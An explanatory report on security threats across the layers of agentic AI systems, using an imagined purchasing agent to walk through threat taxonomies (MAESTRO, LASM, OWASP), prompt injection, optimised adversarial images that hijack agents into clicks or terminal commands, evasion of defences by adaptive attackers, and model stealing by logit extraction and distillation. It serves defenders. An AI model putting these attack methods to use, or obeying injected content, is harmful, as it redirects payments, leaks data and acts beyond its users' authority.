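# Security threats at each layer of an agentic AI stack, from foundation models to agent marketplaces

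## The layers of an agent system and what each one trusts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which only returns an answer, an agent can search a mailbox, change a database record or send a payment, then read the result and choose what to do next.

Access to tools changes what an attack can achieve. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) observe in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* that many failures of a standalone model end with its output, unless a person or program acts on it. But an agent runs in a loop. A manipulated input can alter the model's reasoning and lead to a tool call, which can change a record that the agent later reads again.

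An agent also depends on many parties. One company may train the model, volunteers may maintain the software around it, a cloud provider rents out the machines, and an unknown developer may have written an installed add-on. To keep track of these parts, security researchers divide an agent's architecture into layers, each with its own inputs, trust assumptions and possible defences. Here, a component trusts an input when it uses that input without checking it. A trust boundary is a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted component.

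### One purchase, step by step

An employee at an imaginary manufacturer asks the purchasing department's agent to order 500 ball bearings from an approved supplier, for delivery by the end of the month.

The agent's foundation model, the large pretrained model that does its reasoning, takes in and produces only text. It doesn't access the mailbox or the accounts directly. The framework around it is ordinary software that assembles the model's input, reads its output and runs any tool the output names.

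For this order, the framework starts with the company's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the employee's request. It adds the text of a skill, an installable package of instructions, often with code, for a particular task. This skill compares quotes, and the company got it from a marketplace, a public catalogue of such add-ons. The model first outputs a request to search the mailbox for recent quotes. The framework runs the search, appends the emails to the text and calls the model again.

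Next the agent checks its memory, which holds notes from earlier sessions on which supplier delivered late in the spring and which bank account each supplier uses. Two suppliers have their own agents, so the purchasing agent exchanges messages with those agents about price and delivery. Then it creates an order in the accounts system and schedules a deposit in the payment system. It reaches both through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools and data. Finally, it writes a new note to memory. A log records every call.

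The agent uses the payment system by presenting an access token, a string that lets whoever holds it use an account or service within set limits. The payment system checks the token and its limits, but not the reason for the payment. If the token allows payments of up to €20,000, a €19,000 payment to a fraudster passes the same checks as one to a supplier.

By the time the model picks a supplier, the company's instructions, the employee's request, the skill and several emails from outsiders are all in one stretch of text. Real frameworks work this way too. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) describes how one of them, OpenClaw, builds the model's input at run time from tool lists, skills, start-up files and session information. The paper attributes the weakness to this mixing, because the model often cannot reliably tell instructions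 from data.

Prompt injection exploits this. It is text in an agent's input that the model follows as an instruction even though its author has no authority to give one. In the direct form, someone types the text to the agent. In the indirect form, the text arrives inside something the agent reads, such as a web page, a document or an email from a supplier. An attacker using the indirect form needs only the manufacturer's email address, not an account there.

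### MAESTRO's seven layers

In February 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, published MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome), a scheme for classifying such dangers. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The table applies these layers to the purchasing agent, with one threat from each of Huang's lists.

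| Layer | Parts of the purchasing agent | A characteristic threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model that reads quotes and picks the next step | Adversarial examples: an attacker optimises an input until the model gives the output the attacker wants |
| 2. Data operations | Memory notes; the store of old quotes and contracts | Poisoning: someone plants false content, such as a wrong bank account |
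| 3. Agent frameworks | The software that assembles the model's input and runs tool calls | Malicious code in a library that the framework loads |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The cloud servers and containers on which everything runs | A container image with hidden malicious code |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests before each update; the log of tool calls | Logs or dashboards that expose confidential prices |
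| 6. Security and compliance | Payment limits, access rules, a second agent that screens for fraud | False data that leads the screening agent to misjudge threats |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The marketplace skill, the suppliers' agents, the links to the accounts and payment systems | A malicious agent that poses as a legitimate service |

Huang describes security and compliance as a vertical layer that cuts across all the others. The payment system seems to belong under the agent ecosystem, even though the framework calls it, because Huang lists both tool misuse and weaknesses in the links to other systems under that layer.

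Huang lists both poisoned training data and model stealing (copying a model's parameters or abilities without permission) under foundation models and again under data operations. Other threats, including supply-chain compromise and lateral movement, belong to no single layer. A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through a component they already trust and install. For the manufacturer, that could be a harmful update to the quote-comparison skill. Lateral movement means using access to one system or agent to gain access to others. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into a container, uses that access to put malicious data into the agent's data store, and so corrupts the next update of the model.

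### What each layer takes on trust

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, April 2026) presents the Layered Attack Surface Model (LASM), which starts from the assumptions built into each part of an agent rather than from what can go wrong, as Huang's lists do. LASM also has seven layers, but it divides them differently.

| LASM layer | What the layer takes on trust | The assumption in the purchasing agent |
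|---|---|---|
| Foundation | The pretrained weights and the model's safety training | The model has no hidden behaviour |
| Cognitive | The model's own chain of reasoning | An earlier conclusion, such as "this supplier is cheapest", still holds |
| Memory | Whatever a search of the memory returns | The bank account on file belongs to the supplier |
| Tool execution | Tool outputs, as facts about the world | The emails in the search results are real quotes |
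| Coordination | Messages from other agents, according to their role or rank | The supplier's agent really acts for the supplier |
| Ecosystem | Installed tools, packages and models, as harmless | The marketplace skill compares quotes and does nothing else |
| Governance | Logs, as a faithful record of what the agent intended | The log explains why a payment went out |

These assumptions are reasonable, since an agent that checked every fact before every step would save nobody any work. But a falsehood accepted at one layer can pass to the next. Suppose an email from an unknown sender gives a false account number for a supplier. The email reaches the agent as a tool output, which the agent takes as fact. The model reasons from it, and the agent saves the number in a note at the end of the session. A month later, the agent retrieves the note from memory, with nothing to show that the number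 came from that email. Chu notes that frameworks typically feed tool outputs back to the model without marking how far to trust them.

Chu writes that a typical deployment is supposed to rank the developer's instructions first, then those of the operator (the organisation that runs the agent), then the user's, and content from the environment last. In practice, most agents treat content from the environment as highly trusted. Chu calls this principal trust inversion, where a principal is anyone whose instructions the agent might follow, and traces every attack on the tool layer in a survey of 116 papers to it. This sweeping result rests on one person's classification of the papers, but it agrees with Xu and Chen's account of instructions and data in a single text.

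MAESTRO has a layer for the machines, which LASM lacks. The threats Huang lists there imply that this layer trusts container images to hold only what the company's engineers put in them, and trusts that nobody has tampered with the scripts that set up the servers. Where a company uses AI agents as guards, the security layer also trusts the data those agents rely on. The manufacturer's fraud-screening agent, for example, relies on its training data and on the transaction records it receives, and an attacker who can falsify either one can mislead it.

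### Why the layers differ from scheme to scheme

MAESTRO and LASM both divide an agent system into seven layers, but they choose different layers. The clearest difference is in how they treat the model itself. MAESTRO gives it one layer, while LASM gives it two, foundation and cognitive, although both consist of the same neural network with the same weights. In LASM, Chu puts two things in separate layers if they have independent trust boundaries and need different defences. An input that exploits the trained weights and a false premise that misleads the model's planning meet both conditions, so they go in separate layers, even though there is no identifiable boundary between those layers in the software. Chu acknowledges this and describes LASM as "an analytical framework for locating security controls".

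The Cloud Security Alliance has since redrawn its own map. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), which the alliance put out in June 2026 as a draft for open peer review, goes from seven layers to ten and groups them in three domains. The domains come from a companion document, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026):

- Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge (layers 1 to 3)
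- Agency, Environment, and Execution (layers 4 to 7)
- Governance and Accountability (layers 8 to 10)

The draft now describes governance, safety, monitoring and identity management as horizontal layers that cut across the others. The 2025 version had a vertical cross-cutting layer instead. Another draft, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), covers the controls that keep an agent under its owner's authority. It spreads these controls across all ten layers rather than giving them a layer of their own.

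Xu and Chen use only four layers: context and instruction, tool and action, state and persistence, and ecosystem and automation. They order them by the stages of an attack, in which hostile text enters through the context, leads to an action through a tool, persists in stored state and spreads through the ecosystem.

Between February 2025 and June 2026, successive schemes divided agent systems into seven layers, a different seven, four, and then ten. The schemes differ because people draw layers for different purposes, and the sensible test of a scheme is whether it helps someone find a weak assumption and a place to put a control. The marketplace skill, for example, has instructions that enter the model's context and a script that runs as code, and it comes from a public catalogue. Defenders could correctly place it in different layers depending on whether they were worried about the text,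 the script or the publisher.

For the manufacturer, MAESTRO's practical advantage is that it covers servers and monitoring, which a company of any size already has staff for. LASM is better on tools and other agents, which it treats separately, and it makes each part's assumptions clearer.

### Describing an attacker

A layer's assumptions matter only if an attacker can break them, which depends on the attacker's position in the system. Chu describes attackers along four dimensions.

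An attacker can have one of three **positions**. An external attacker has no access to the system but can put content where the agent will read it. A semi-trusted attacker has legitimate but limited access, like an employee allowed to place small orders. A supply-chain attacker can tamper with a component before the company receives it.

The attacker's **knowledge** ranges from black-box (seeing only inputs and outputs) through grey-box (knowing the architecture but not the model's weights) to white-box (full access). The manufacturer's choice of model partly determines this level, because any attacker can study a model at leisure if its weights are free to download.

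**Goal** follows the traditional division in computer security. An attack on confidentiality extracts private data, an attack on integrity changes what the agent does, and an attack on availability stops it from working. Chu considers integrity the main target at every layer, because an agent usually does harm by taking an action its user did not want.

**Persistence** separates a single attempt from a campaign over many sessions.

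A fraudster who emails one false quote in the hope of one misdirected payment is an external, black-box attacker who targets integrity and tries once. If the same fraudster gets a false bank account into the agent's memory, only the attack's persistence changes, but the company is much worse off because deleting the email no longer removes the danger. The publisher of a harmful skill attacks through the supply chain and may keep a foothold until somebody uninstalls the package. A competitor who wants the company's purchase prices targets confidentiality and might get the prices through a supplier's agent that asks the right questions.

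Chu also lists six classes of people and systems whose honesty an agent may depend on. For the purchasing agent, they are the developer who built it, the manufacturer that operates it, the employee who uses it, the suppliers' agents, the publishers of its components, and the environment, which here is mostly the inbox. Which layers are at risk depends on which of the six is hostile. A dishonest developer could poison the model's training or write harmful standing instructions, while a dishonest correspondent can affect only what the agent reads. Chu concludes that a defence which assumes all six are honest is unsound. A company that screens its incoming email but installs skills without reading them is assuming that the skills' publishers are honest.

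### A list of attacks beside a map of layers

Many security teams will first encounter these threats in a ranked list from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. OWASP is an online community under a non-profit foundation, and its top-ten lists have long been a baseline in software security. In December 2025 it published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies, according to OWASP (2025). The list groups risks by type of attack or failure. The definitions below follow the short ones in Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*.

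| OWASP entry | Meaning | How it might look in the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Injected instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent's goals or plans | An email turns a price comparison into an order |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses legitimate tools in harmful ways | The agent cancels valid orders in the accounts system |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits delegated or inherited access | A thief makes transfers with the agent's payment token |
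| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Third-party agents, tools or update channels carry tampering | The quote-comparison skill receives a malicious update |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or runs has effects nobody intended | The skill's script changes files on the server |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Corrupted stored content biases later actions | A false bank account sits in memory |
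| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Weak checks let someone forge or alter messages between agents | A forged offer appears to come from a supplier's agent |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads across agents, tools and workflows | One wrong price sets off orders, invoices and payments |
| 9. Human–agent trust exploitation | People approve unsafe actions because they trust the agent | An employee signs off a payment after reading a polished explanation |
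| 10. Rogue agents | An agent drifts, or falls under someone else's control, and acts beyond its scope | The agent buys goods that nobody requested |

The list's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), present it as a response to real events, writing in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that "These are not theoretical risks". Their announcement names a specific incident for six of the ten entries, but not for identity abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures or the exploitation of human trust. Two of those four concern systems of several connected agents, where Baek and colleagues also found less experimental work, at least among the studies they selected.

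Chu argues that sorting threats by type rather than by layer sends defenders to the wrong place, and offers two incidents as evidence. In one, an MCP server secretly copied its users' emails to an outsider. In the other, a file in a software project led a coding assistant to run an attacker's code. An older OWASP list, the Top 10 for applications of large language models, put both under insecure plugin design, but their remedies have little in common. Checking where the server came from would have helped in the first case, and isolating what the assistant could run would have helped in the second.

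The criticism is fair to the older list but less so to the agentic one, which has separate entries for supply chains and code execution, so the two incidents would probably fall under different entries. The false bank account could still count as either goal hijack or memory poisoning, since both cover poisoned content. The name "goal hijack" also doesn't indicate whether to put the control on the inbox, the memory or the marketplace.

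The two ways of sorting work better together. *Overview*, part of a threat-modelling playbook that draws on an earlier OWASP guide, describes MAESTRO as a complement to OWASP's threat categories. Baek and colleagues go further and argue that any single way of sorting can hide the path of a compromise. They give each threat four labels: the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates, and the kind of agent architecture on which researchers have tested it. The false bank account would affect memory, cross the boundary between the agent and outside content, and violate integrity. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that these labels still leave out the order of events. To recover it, someone at the manufacturer has to trace the missing money back to the payment, then to the note in memory, and then to the email.

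## Adversarial examples against the foundation model

A fraudster can also use an image to give the purchasing agent a false bank account number. Suppose a supplier emails its invoices as scanned images, and the fraudster sends the manufacturer a copy of one with faint changes to its pixels. An employee who opens the altered scan sees the supplier's real account number, but the agent's foundation model outputs the fraudster's. The scan is an adversarial example because the fraudster optimised its pixels to produce that output.

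### The optimisation problem

Let x be the original scan, written as a long list of pixel values, and let δ be the change to each value. The model f gives a probability to every possible output, and y* is the output the attacker wants. The loss L is high when the model gives y* a low probability and low when it gives y* a high one. The attacker's problem is then:

minimise L(f(x + δ), y*) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

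The condition on the right means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and recent attacks on agents set ε to 16 or 32.

The gradient of the loss shows how fast, and in which direction, the loss changes with each pixel value. If gᵢ is the gradient for value i, the best small change moves every value by ε against the sign of its gradient, which lowers the loss by roughly ε times the sum of all the |gᵢ|. A scan with a million pixels has three million colour values, so changes too faint to notice can add up to a large effect. The estimate holds only close to x, so attackers use projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, recalculates the gradient each time and trims any change that exceeds ε.

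Adversarial examples against agents must meet additional constraints. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that operate a computer from screenshots. The attacker usually controls only one patch of the screen, such as a picture in a social media post, and the patch must still work after the agent's software resizes the screenshot. It must also make the model output text in the exact format that the software turns into clicks and keystrokes. The paper's method requires the model's weights to compute the gradient.

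An attacker can't change text by tiny amounts, as they can the shade of a pixel, because a model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. The attacker can use gradients to find promising swaps, but still has to turn each one into a real token and test it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, consider gradient attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that change the wording directly, often using a second language model to propose the changes.

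Research on adversarial examples began with image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made barely visible changes to photographs that a network had classified correctly, and the network then labelled them all "ostrich". They also found that examples built for one network often fooled others. In one test on handwritten digits, a second network misread 20.3% of the examples built for the first, but none of the digits altered with a larger amount of random noise. Ten years later, researchers applied the idea to language models by optimising a suffix, a short string added to a request. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimise a 20-token suffix.

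### Why examples carry over to other models

An attacker who can't get the target's weights can build an adversarial example on a downloadable model and try it on the target. This works when the example transfers. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) defines transferring as misleading models with different architectures and training data.

One explanation for why the same change can fool different networks is that they rely on the same features. Any network that recognises sharks probably uses something like a shark's outline, according to *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), so a change that disturbs the outline harms them all. Under a particular model of how the data arise, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) gives a lower bound on the chance that a single small change fools two classifiers at once. This bound equals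 the bound for one classifier minus twice the rate at which the two disagree, so disagreement on 1% of inputs lowers it by only two percentage points. The theorem shows that shared weaknesses exist, but not that an attacker with only one of the models can find them.

Adversarial examples transfer much better between closely related models. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, optimised product images against one vision-language model and tested them on others. The attack worked in 81% to 94% of cases on close relatives, which largely share the part that processes images, but in only 4.5% to 24% on models with a different architecture. An agent built on a lightly modified open model is therefore much more exposed to transferred attacks than one whose model has no public relative.

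### From a wrong output to a wrong action

In their main experiment, Han and colleagues attacked agents that shop and book on websites. The attacker had full access to the agent's code and model while preparing an altered image, but afterwards controlled only that image on the page. The researchers chose 2,250 tasks that the agent completed correctly without the attack by picking a different item. With the altered image, the agent clicked the attacker's item in 91.9% of cases on average, compared with 17.4% for the strongest earlier attack.

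Earlier attacks targeted a fixed output, such as "click item 3", although the item's number changes whenever the page loads in a different order. Han and colleagues optimised their attack over many arrangements of the page, and only for the part of the output that the agent's software uses. They also followed one agent's tasks to the end. The agent clicked the attacker's item in 90.0% of cases and completed the purchase, booking or choice of provider in 86.9%. Pop-ups, login pages and loading errors caused most of the failures between click and completion.

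Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) pursued a much harder goal in *AgentHijack*. They placed an optimised patch on web pages that computer-use agents visited during harmless tasks, aiming to make the agent open a terminal and run a command, such as one that copied a private key or stopped a service. They trained a separate patch on each of five open models and ran 600 cases. The model produced the attacker's text in 84.5% of them, the agent's software accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the computer's state changed as intended in 20.3%. One model produced the text in all 120 of its cases, but none led to the intended change.

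The difference between 86.9% and 20.3% probably comes from what the attacker wanted the agent to do. A shopping agent is about to click on some product anyway, so the attack only has to change which one. A terminal command is unrelated to the agent's task, and it can fail at any stage between the model's output and the operating system. Liu and colleagues' patch was also sensitive to placement, producing the target text in 11 of 12 trials at its original position and in none of 96 after they moved it.

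The altered invoice is closer to the shopping case, because paying invoices is the purchasing agent's job. The attacker needs to change only the account number, although that is a longer target than the label of one item. If a chatbot misread the number, the employee would get one wrong line and could check it against the scan. But the purchasing agent schedules the deposit and saves the number to memory, where it can also misdirect later payments. The bearings may still arrive on time. In some of Liu and colleagues' successful attacks, the agent ran the attacker's command and then returned to its original task.

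Both experiments used open models of 4 to 34 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial models, and assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the target. Their success rates are best read as a measure of how often a well-informed attacker can succeed against an agent built on a small open model.

### How this differs from prompt injection

The altered scan works because the model learned in training to map some pixel patterns to outputs that no person would expect. The scan contains no message. A plain-language prompt injection, such as a line in an email telling the agent to use a new account, exploits the model's training to follow instructions, and anyone who read the email would understand the request.

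The distinction determines which defence can work. Han and colleagues tested a detector that looks for injected text on web pages, but their attack still succeeded in 86.5% of cases because it contained no such text. A tool that rates the risk of each action before the agent takes it made no difference, presumably because a click on a product looks harmless. Chu's objection to sorting threats by type applies here, since an optimised perturbation and a poisoned memory both count as "adversarial inputs" but need defences in different layers.

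Some attacks fall in between. An attacker can write a readable instruction on an image, or use optimisation to find the most persuasive wording for an injection. Most recent tests of model-level defences use injections optimised in this way.

### Adversarial training and input filtering

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training process. If θ stands for the model's weights and y for the correct output, the developer's problem is:

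minimise over θ the average of [ maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

In adversarial training, an attack finds the change to each training example that causes the largest error in the current model, and the developer then adjusts the weights so that the model still gives the correct answer. Nasr and colleagues point out that for image models, only training that generates new attacks throughout has produced real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack used in training. Training on a fixed collection of old attacks fails as soon as the attacker uses a different attack.

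For text, the inner search takes a lot of compute. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) made it practical by having a language model propose the injections, with up to 240 attempts for each of about 19,000 examples. Training a model with 8 billion parameters took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. *SecPO* also corrected a flaw in the usual training objective, which keeps the new model close to the old one so that it doesn't lose its skills. The usual objective compares the two models on inputs that contain an injection, where the old model misbehaves. *SecPO* instead compares the new model's response to the injected input with the old model's response to the same input without the injection.

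They then used the injections to train a 27-billion-parameter model and attacked it on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs for tool-using agents. With up to 800 attempts per task, the attacker succeeded on 8.8% of the tasks, compared with 78.8% for the same model trained by an earlier method, Meta-SecAlign. The model did about as well as before on ordinary work. Most of the attacks that still worked presented the unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. The protection also carried over to instructions written on images, where no attacks succeeded. That result doesn't show that it would stop an altered scan with no added writing.

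Input filtering tries to catch or weaken the attack before the model reads it. Against the altered product images, Han and colleagues found that each filter either left most of the attack intact or damaged the agent's own work:

| Treatment of every product image | Attack success | Tasks done correctly without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 100% |
| Slight blur | 82.5% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 75.2% | 89.3% |
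| Strong random noise | 45.7% | 58.5% |

Noise strong enough to halve the attack's success would also make the purchasing agent misread honest invoices.

### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

A developer can test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks or against an adaptive attacker, who studies the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. Most of these defences had reportedly kept attack success rates near zero. They were designed to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to make the model break its rules. The team generated attacks using gradients, reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search over wordings, and a public competition with more than 500 participants.

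Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Two of the defences emphasise the user's request by marking trusted text or repeating the request after the untrusted text. Attack success against these rose from as little as 1% to above 95%, and success against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Of four filters that scan for malicious text, three had attack success rates above 90% and the fourth had a rate of 71%. The human participants together broke every scenario in a subset used for comparison, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

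These figures don't measure how likely an attack on a company is to succeed. Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not tightly limit computing power, because they were testing whether each defence holds at all. Cost still matters to a fraudster, and Chen and colleagues found that their training raised the average cost of a successful attack from about $6 to $35. That increase might deter someone seeking small sums, but it is unlikely to deter someone seeking a €19,000 payment.

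Newer models resist better. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes 16 cooperating AI agents that searched for injections in 100 simulated scenarios, with at most 320 tries in each. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model resisted the strongest attacker, which ran on Gemini 4 Argon.

| Model under attack | Held out for 150 tries | Held out for all 320 |
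|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (open weights) | 1% | 1% |

The researchers switched off the defences that Google runs outside the Gemini models. They also made the attacker's goal a harmless but irrelevant tool call, so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising a theft. Both choices probably make the models look weaker than they would be in a deployed product. The results also depended on the attacker's strength. When the attacking agents ran on older Gemini models, Gemini 4 Argon withstood 150 tries in every scenario.

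Other recent tests also found leading models vulnerable. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained an attacking model against a series of increasingly robust targets, and it then succeeded against models it hadn't been trained against. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Anthropic's Fable 5 and 8.19% of the time against its successor, Fable 5.1. Companies therefore can't assume that upgrading a model makes it more robust.

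For the manufacturer, the choice of model clearly matters, but limiting the number of tries may help less than the table suggests. Instead of sending 320 emails, a fraudster can practise on the same commercial model through their own account and send only the version that worked. They would still have to guess the purchasing agent's instructions and tools, whereas Chen and colleagues' tests assume the attacker already knows the user's request and the surrounding data.

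## Model stealing through queries and distillation

A fraudster who practises on the purchasing agent's commercial model risks having the account closed, because the provider receives every query. With a private copy, the fraudster could practise unobserved.

An attacker can steal a model by working out its exact parameters from its answers, by training another model to answer equally well without needing to match its parameters, or by breaking into the servers that store its weights. Protecting the stored weights depends on the security of the hosting.

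### Recovering the output layer

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) presented the first attack to extract precise parameters from commercial language models through queries alone. The attack recovers only the last layer, and OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to block it or make it more expensive.

Before a language model picks its next token, it condenses everything it has read into a list of d numbers, the hidden vector h. The last layer is a matrix W with d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the two gives every token a score:

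z = Wh

The model then turns these scores into probabilities. The hidden dimension d is much smaller than the vocabulary size. The LLaMA models, for example, have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden dimension between 4,096 and 8,192.

Suppose an attacker can see all the scores and sends n different prompts. Let Q be the matrix whose columns are the n score vectors, and H the matrix whose columns are the n hidden vectors. Then:

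Q = WH

The rank of a matrix is the size of the largest set of its columns in which no column is a weighted sum of the others. A product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors, and W has only d columns, so the rank of Q never exceeds d. With at least d varied prompts, it almost always equals d. The attacker therefore sends prompts until the rank stops rising, and takes that rank as the hidden dimension.

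To recover W, the attacker uses a singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a product, Q = UΣVᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular to one another, and so are those of V. Σ holds the singular values, which measure how far Q extends in each direction. Only d of them are above zero, and the attacker discards the rest. Since VᵀV is the identity matrix, multiplying both sides of WH = UΣVᵀ by V gives:

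UΣ = W(HV) = WG

Here G = HV is an invertible d × d matrix. The attacker can calculate UΣ from the scores, which gives W multiplied by an unknown G. The scores aren't enough to determine G, because a model with output layer WG and hidden vectors G⁻¹h would produce the same scores.

In a toy model with four tokens and two hidden dimensions, four prompts produce the hidden vectors (2, 0), (0, 2), (8, 6) and (6, 8). The attacker sees only the scores and calculates the last column from them.

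| Token | True row of W | Scores on prompts 1 to 4 | Recovered row of WG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2, 0, 8, 6 | (10, 2) |
| B | (0, 1) | 0, 2, 6, 8 | (10, −2) |
| C | (1, 1) | 2, 2, 14, 14 | (20, 0) |
| D | (1, −1) | 2, −2, 2, −2 | (0, 4) |

The four-by-four score matrix has rank 2 out of a possible 4, because the scores on prompt 3 are four times those on prompt 1 plus three times those on prompt 2, and the scores on prompt 4 are a similar mixture. Its singular values are about 24.5, 4.9, 0 and 0. The decomposition has turned each true row (a, b) into (10(a + b), 2(a − b)), a rule the attacker doesn't know. This preserves the relations between tokens, so row C is still the sum of rows A and B, and row D is still their difference.

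In real models, rounding errors keep the surplus singular values slightly above zero, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the sharpest drop from one value to the next. This recovered the hidden dimension to within one for five of six open models. The sixth, GPT-2 Small, nominally has 768 dimensions but effectively uses only 757, the number the attack found.

Commercial services didn't return all the scores. OpenAI's service returned log probabilities for the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the score of chosen tokens, which together were enough to reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the last layer of two older models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5, they measured only the hidden dimension, which OpenAI asked them not to publish, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost about $2,000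 for one and $8,000 for the other.

One of the proposed defences was to refuse requests that use both features at once, since the attack costs about ten times as much without the combination. Removing the scoring feature altogether would also affect developers who use it to keep a model's output in a fixed format.

The attack recovered only the last layer, which in LLaMA 65B, one of the open models tested, has about 262 million parameters, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers and no immediate practical use for the stolen one.

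Token probabilities can also leak information about the training data. In membership inference, an attacker tests whether a particular record was in that data. Models tend to assign a higher probability to text they were trained on than to similar text they weren't, so the attacker compares the model's probability for the record with that of a reference model that wasn't trained on it. If the manufacturer had fine-tuned its model on past contracts, a competitor could use this test to check whether a certain contract was among them. The test works best when a model was trained many times on a small set of records. It is much less reliable for a large pretrained model, which was trained on most of its texts only once or a few times and may assign a record a high probability just because it resembles many others.

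### How distillation copies abilities

Distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, copies far more of what makes a model valuable. Suppose a software company wants its own model to be good at comparing suppliers' quotes. It first writes, or has a model generate, tens of thousands of tasks of that kind. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers. It then discards the bad answers, perhaps by checking the totals against the quotes, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest one token at a time. If x is a task and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights to minimise:

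−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token. The sum is low when the student would probably have generated the same answer.

The teacher can also supply the tasks or the grades for reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many tasks and training reinforces the behavior that earned good grades. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the result depends partly on how many outputs the developer can collect and how much computing power it has for training. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that a developer can also target particular skills by choosing the prompts.

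The most useful outputs include the reasoning the teacher writes before it answers. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article by 许, reports that in Anthropic's tests, a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while a student trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%. Anthropic and OpenAI both try to hide the full reasoning from users, which makes the reasoning itself a target for attackers.

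### Campaigns spread over thousands of accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three campaigns targeted skills that agents depend on, such as tool use, coding or multi-step reasoning.

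The average was about 670 exchanges per account. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, another Washington think tank, describes a later campaign that Anthropic attributed to operators linked to Alibaba. It involved 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026. That is about 26 exchanges a day per account, no more than a busy programmer might send. A limit low enough to stop such an account would also stop many paying customers.

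Resellers make these numbers possible by selling access to Claude and other models through large pools of accounts and replacing banned accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

OpenAI found a campaign that spread its prompts even more thinly across users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes an attempt to extract protected reasoning, the record of a model's working that OpenAI withholds from users. On 24 and 25 July, 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts, an average of four each, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, it had counted 15,000 suspicious users. The operators got the model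 to reproduce the reasoning in readable form without breaking its encryption, through a flaw that OpenAI has since fixed. OpenAI linked a core group of the users to Moonshot but, as Johnson notes, published no technical evidence for this.

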